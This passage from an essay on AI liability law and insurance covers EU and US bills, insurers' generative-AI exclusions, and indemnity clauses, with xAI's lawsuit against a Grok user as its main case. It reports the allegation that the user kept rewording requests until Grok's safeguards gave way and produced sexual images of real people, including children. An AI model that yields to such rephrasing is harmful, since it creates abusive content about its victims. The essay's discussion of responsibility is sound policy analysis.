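The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed interest in such a law to recent incidents with agents, including harm during testing. The product directive may not cover harm during testing, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development, according to Stanciuc. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and the fines for breaking them do not compensate victims.

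Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has raised the idea of holding companies liable if their models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a rule would be easier to apply than one covering every bad answer, because it depends on what the model can do, and few companies have such models.

In the United States, people can already sue under state negligence and product liability law, but courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle that by treating AI systems as products and letting injured people sue developers under federal law. It would also stop developers from using contracts with businesses to waive or unreasonably limit their liability. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would give developers that published enough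 about their models immunity from many lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors or lawyers used them. The professionals would remain responsible.

The RISE Act makes most sense where the professional can check the model's answer. A lawyer can look up a case that a model cites, but a radiologist may not be able to tell why a model missed a tumour. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, is a smaller step. It bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't specify which of those companies should pay. More federal and state proposals followed in the summer and autumn of 2026, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*.

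### What insurers will cover

Many companies used to be insured for AI accidents without asking for it, because their ordinary liability policies did not exclude AI, as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) describes three of them in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

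Personal and advertising injury normally includes libel and copyright infringement in advertisements. If Marlow's insurer added the broadest exclusion, Marlow could lose its cover for both the injured buyer and the copied manuals. The AI seller's indemnity might replace the cover for the manuals but not for the injury. Marlow and its insurer would probably also argue over the words "arising out of", because the injury came from a saw and a model had written only one sentence about it.

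Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims. Lyons gives the example of a faulty vision system that passes a whole production run of defective goods. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the new exclusions, but that nobody yet knew how widely they would apply them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

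Some insurers have drafted their own exclusions for AI liabilities. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use them, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at the time.

Other policies still don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, in which this silence could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Erin Kenneally argues in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. Her company aims to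 sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she benefits if they think they lack it.

A few insurers do sell the missing cover. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays legal costs and damages when a customer's AI tool performs worse than expected. Munich Re has insured AI companies' performance guarantees since 2018. Both depend on measuring how the system normally performs, which is easier for a fraud-detection tool than for a general assistant.

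Fraud detection also offers the clearest example of a seller guaranteeing its own software's decisions. Signifyd checks orders for online shops and repays the shop if an order it approved turns out to be fraudulent. The shop contributes little to the mistake, the loss is usually no more than the price of the goods, and one stolen card rarely affects thousands of orders. A guarantee therefore suits fraud even better than an indemnity suits copyright.

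Volvo's chief executive made a bolder promise in 2015, when he said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. People can die in such accidents, so the loss is more than money. But the manufacturer, not the passenger, controls the driving at that moment.

Agents that spend customers' money do not yet come with comparable protection. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. The EU directive would not help them because it excludes purely financial losses.

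### When the user must protect the developer

Some terms require the customer to indemnify the vendor. OpenAI has required business customers to protect it against claims over their own applications, and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, imposes a much broader duty on its users. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* reprints the clause, which requires users to defend xAI and pay its losses from any claim "arising out of or in any way related to" their use of the service or its output.

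On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a user, Terry Harwood, in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he opened accounts under false identities and used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. xAI wants damages, a permanent ban and enforcement of the indemnity, which would make him pay its costs if his victims sued the company. Harwood also faces criminal charges and had not publicly responded to the lawsuit when it was reported. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, calls it one of the first such cases by an AI company against its own user.

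xAI argues that Grok is a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports. By its account, Grok refused the requests and Harwood kept rewording them until he got around its safeguards. If that is true, he should be liable, and no seller should indemnify a person for deliberate abuse. But the same facts suggest that the safeguards were weak. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) points out that his alleged method was simply to keep rephrasing.

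Suing users one at a time is also a slow way to prevent harm on this scale. xAI told the court that it had made 73,604 reports to the American centre for missing and exploited children in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of the year. Most of those images would not have been grounds for an arrest, but a better filter could have blocked many of them at once.

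Under the indemnity, xAI can recover no more than Harwood is able to pay. To use invented figures, if ten victims each won $1 million from xAI and he could pay $50,000, xAI would still bear 99.5% of the loss. The clause is more likely to hurt an ordinary user with savings. Read literally, it also covers an innocent prompt that produces a false statement about someone, because it does not require wrongdoing by the user.

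Courts may not enforce the indemnity in xAI's terms. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That ruling concerned a clause about where users can sue, but a user could make the same argument about the indemnity. KQED reports that courts are inconsistent about whether revised terms bind users. Corey Quinn, a commenter on Techdirt, suspected that xAI hoped Harwood would never respond, so that it could win without anyone challenging the clause. A default judgment like that would carry little weight in later cases.

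Terms of service can't take away the rights of a victim who never agreed to them. One woman suing xAI alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make abusive images of her from a childhood photograph. His agreement with xAI doesn't bind her. A proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes is also going ahead in California after a judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

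Victims who also use the service are in a weaker position. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer, sued in New York over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. Musk's company, xAI, countersued almost immediately because its terms require users to bring disputes in Texas (Fortune, 2026). In August it asked a Texas court to let its case against her continue (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). As more people sign up for AI services, fewer victims will be non-users. The European rule against limiting liability by contract protects injured people whether or not they are customers, though it does not cover privacy violations by themselves.

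### Who should bear the loss

Developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than their customers can. One improvement to a model protects everyone who uses it, and a developer that receives complaints from thousands of businesses can notice a fault that each business sees only once. Developers also tend to have more money. Van Sparrentak told the European Parliament that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative", and she said that people hold the manufacturer liable.

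But a charger has one use, while people use the same AI model to write birthday cards and to work out drug doses, and the developer often doesn't know which. If the developer had to pay for every mistake, it would have to charge card writers for the hospitals' risks or refuse to serve hospitals. Customers who could easily have checked an answer would also have less reason to do so. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what they do with a tool, though he found xAI's lawsuit hard to accept because xAI's owner had promoted this kind of use.

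Sharing the loss is better than putting it all on one side, as long as the victim doesn't have to wait while the two sides argue. In Marlow's case, the buyer should be able to collect the full $500,000 from whichever liable company can pay. If the contract then split the cost equally, Marlow would pay $250,000, just enough to make the specialist worth hiring, and the developer would have a reason to improve its safety advice. The split should depend on the harm. Marlow should pay most of the cost of a biased ranking that came from its own hiring records, and the developer should pay nearly all of it if thieves broke into its servers.

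An equal split would not work for Tideline's $50 million accident, because Tideline couldn't pay its half. The developer would have to cover the rest or require Tideline to buy insurance before using the model. The EU directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.
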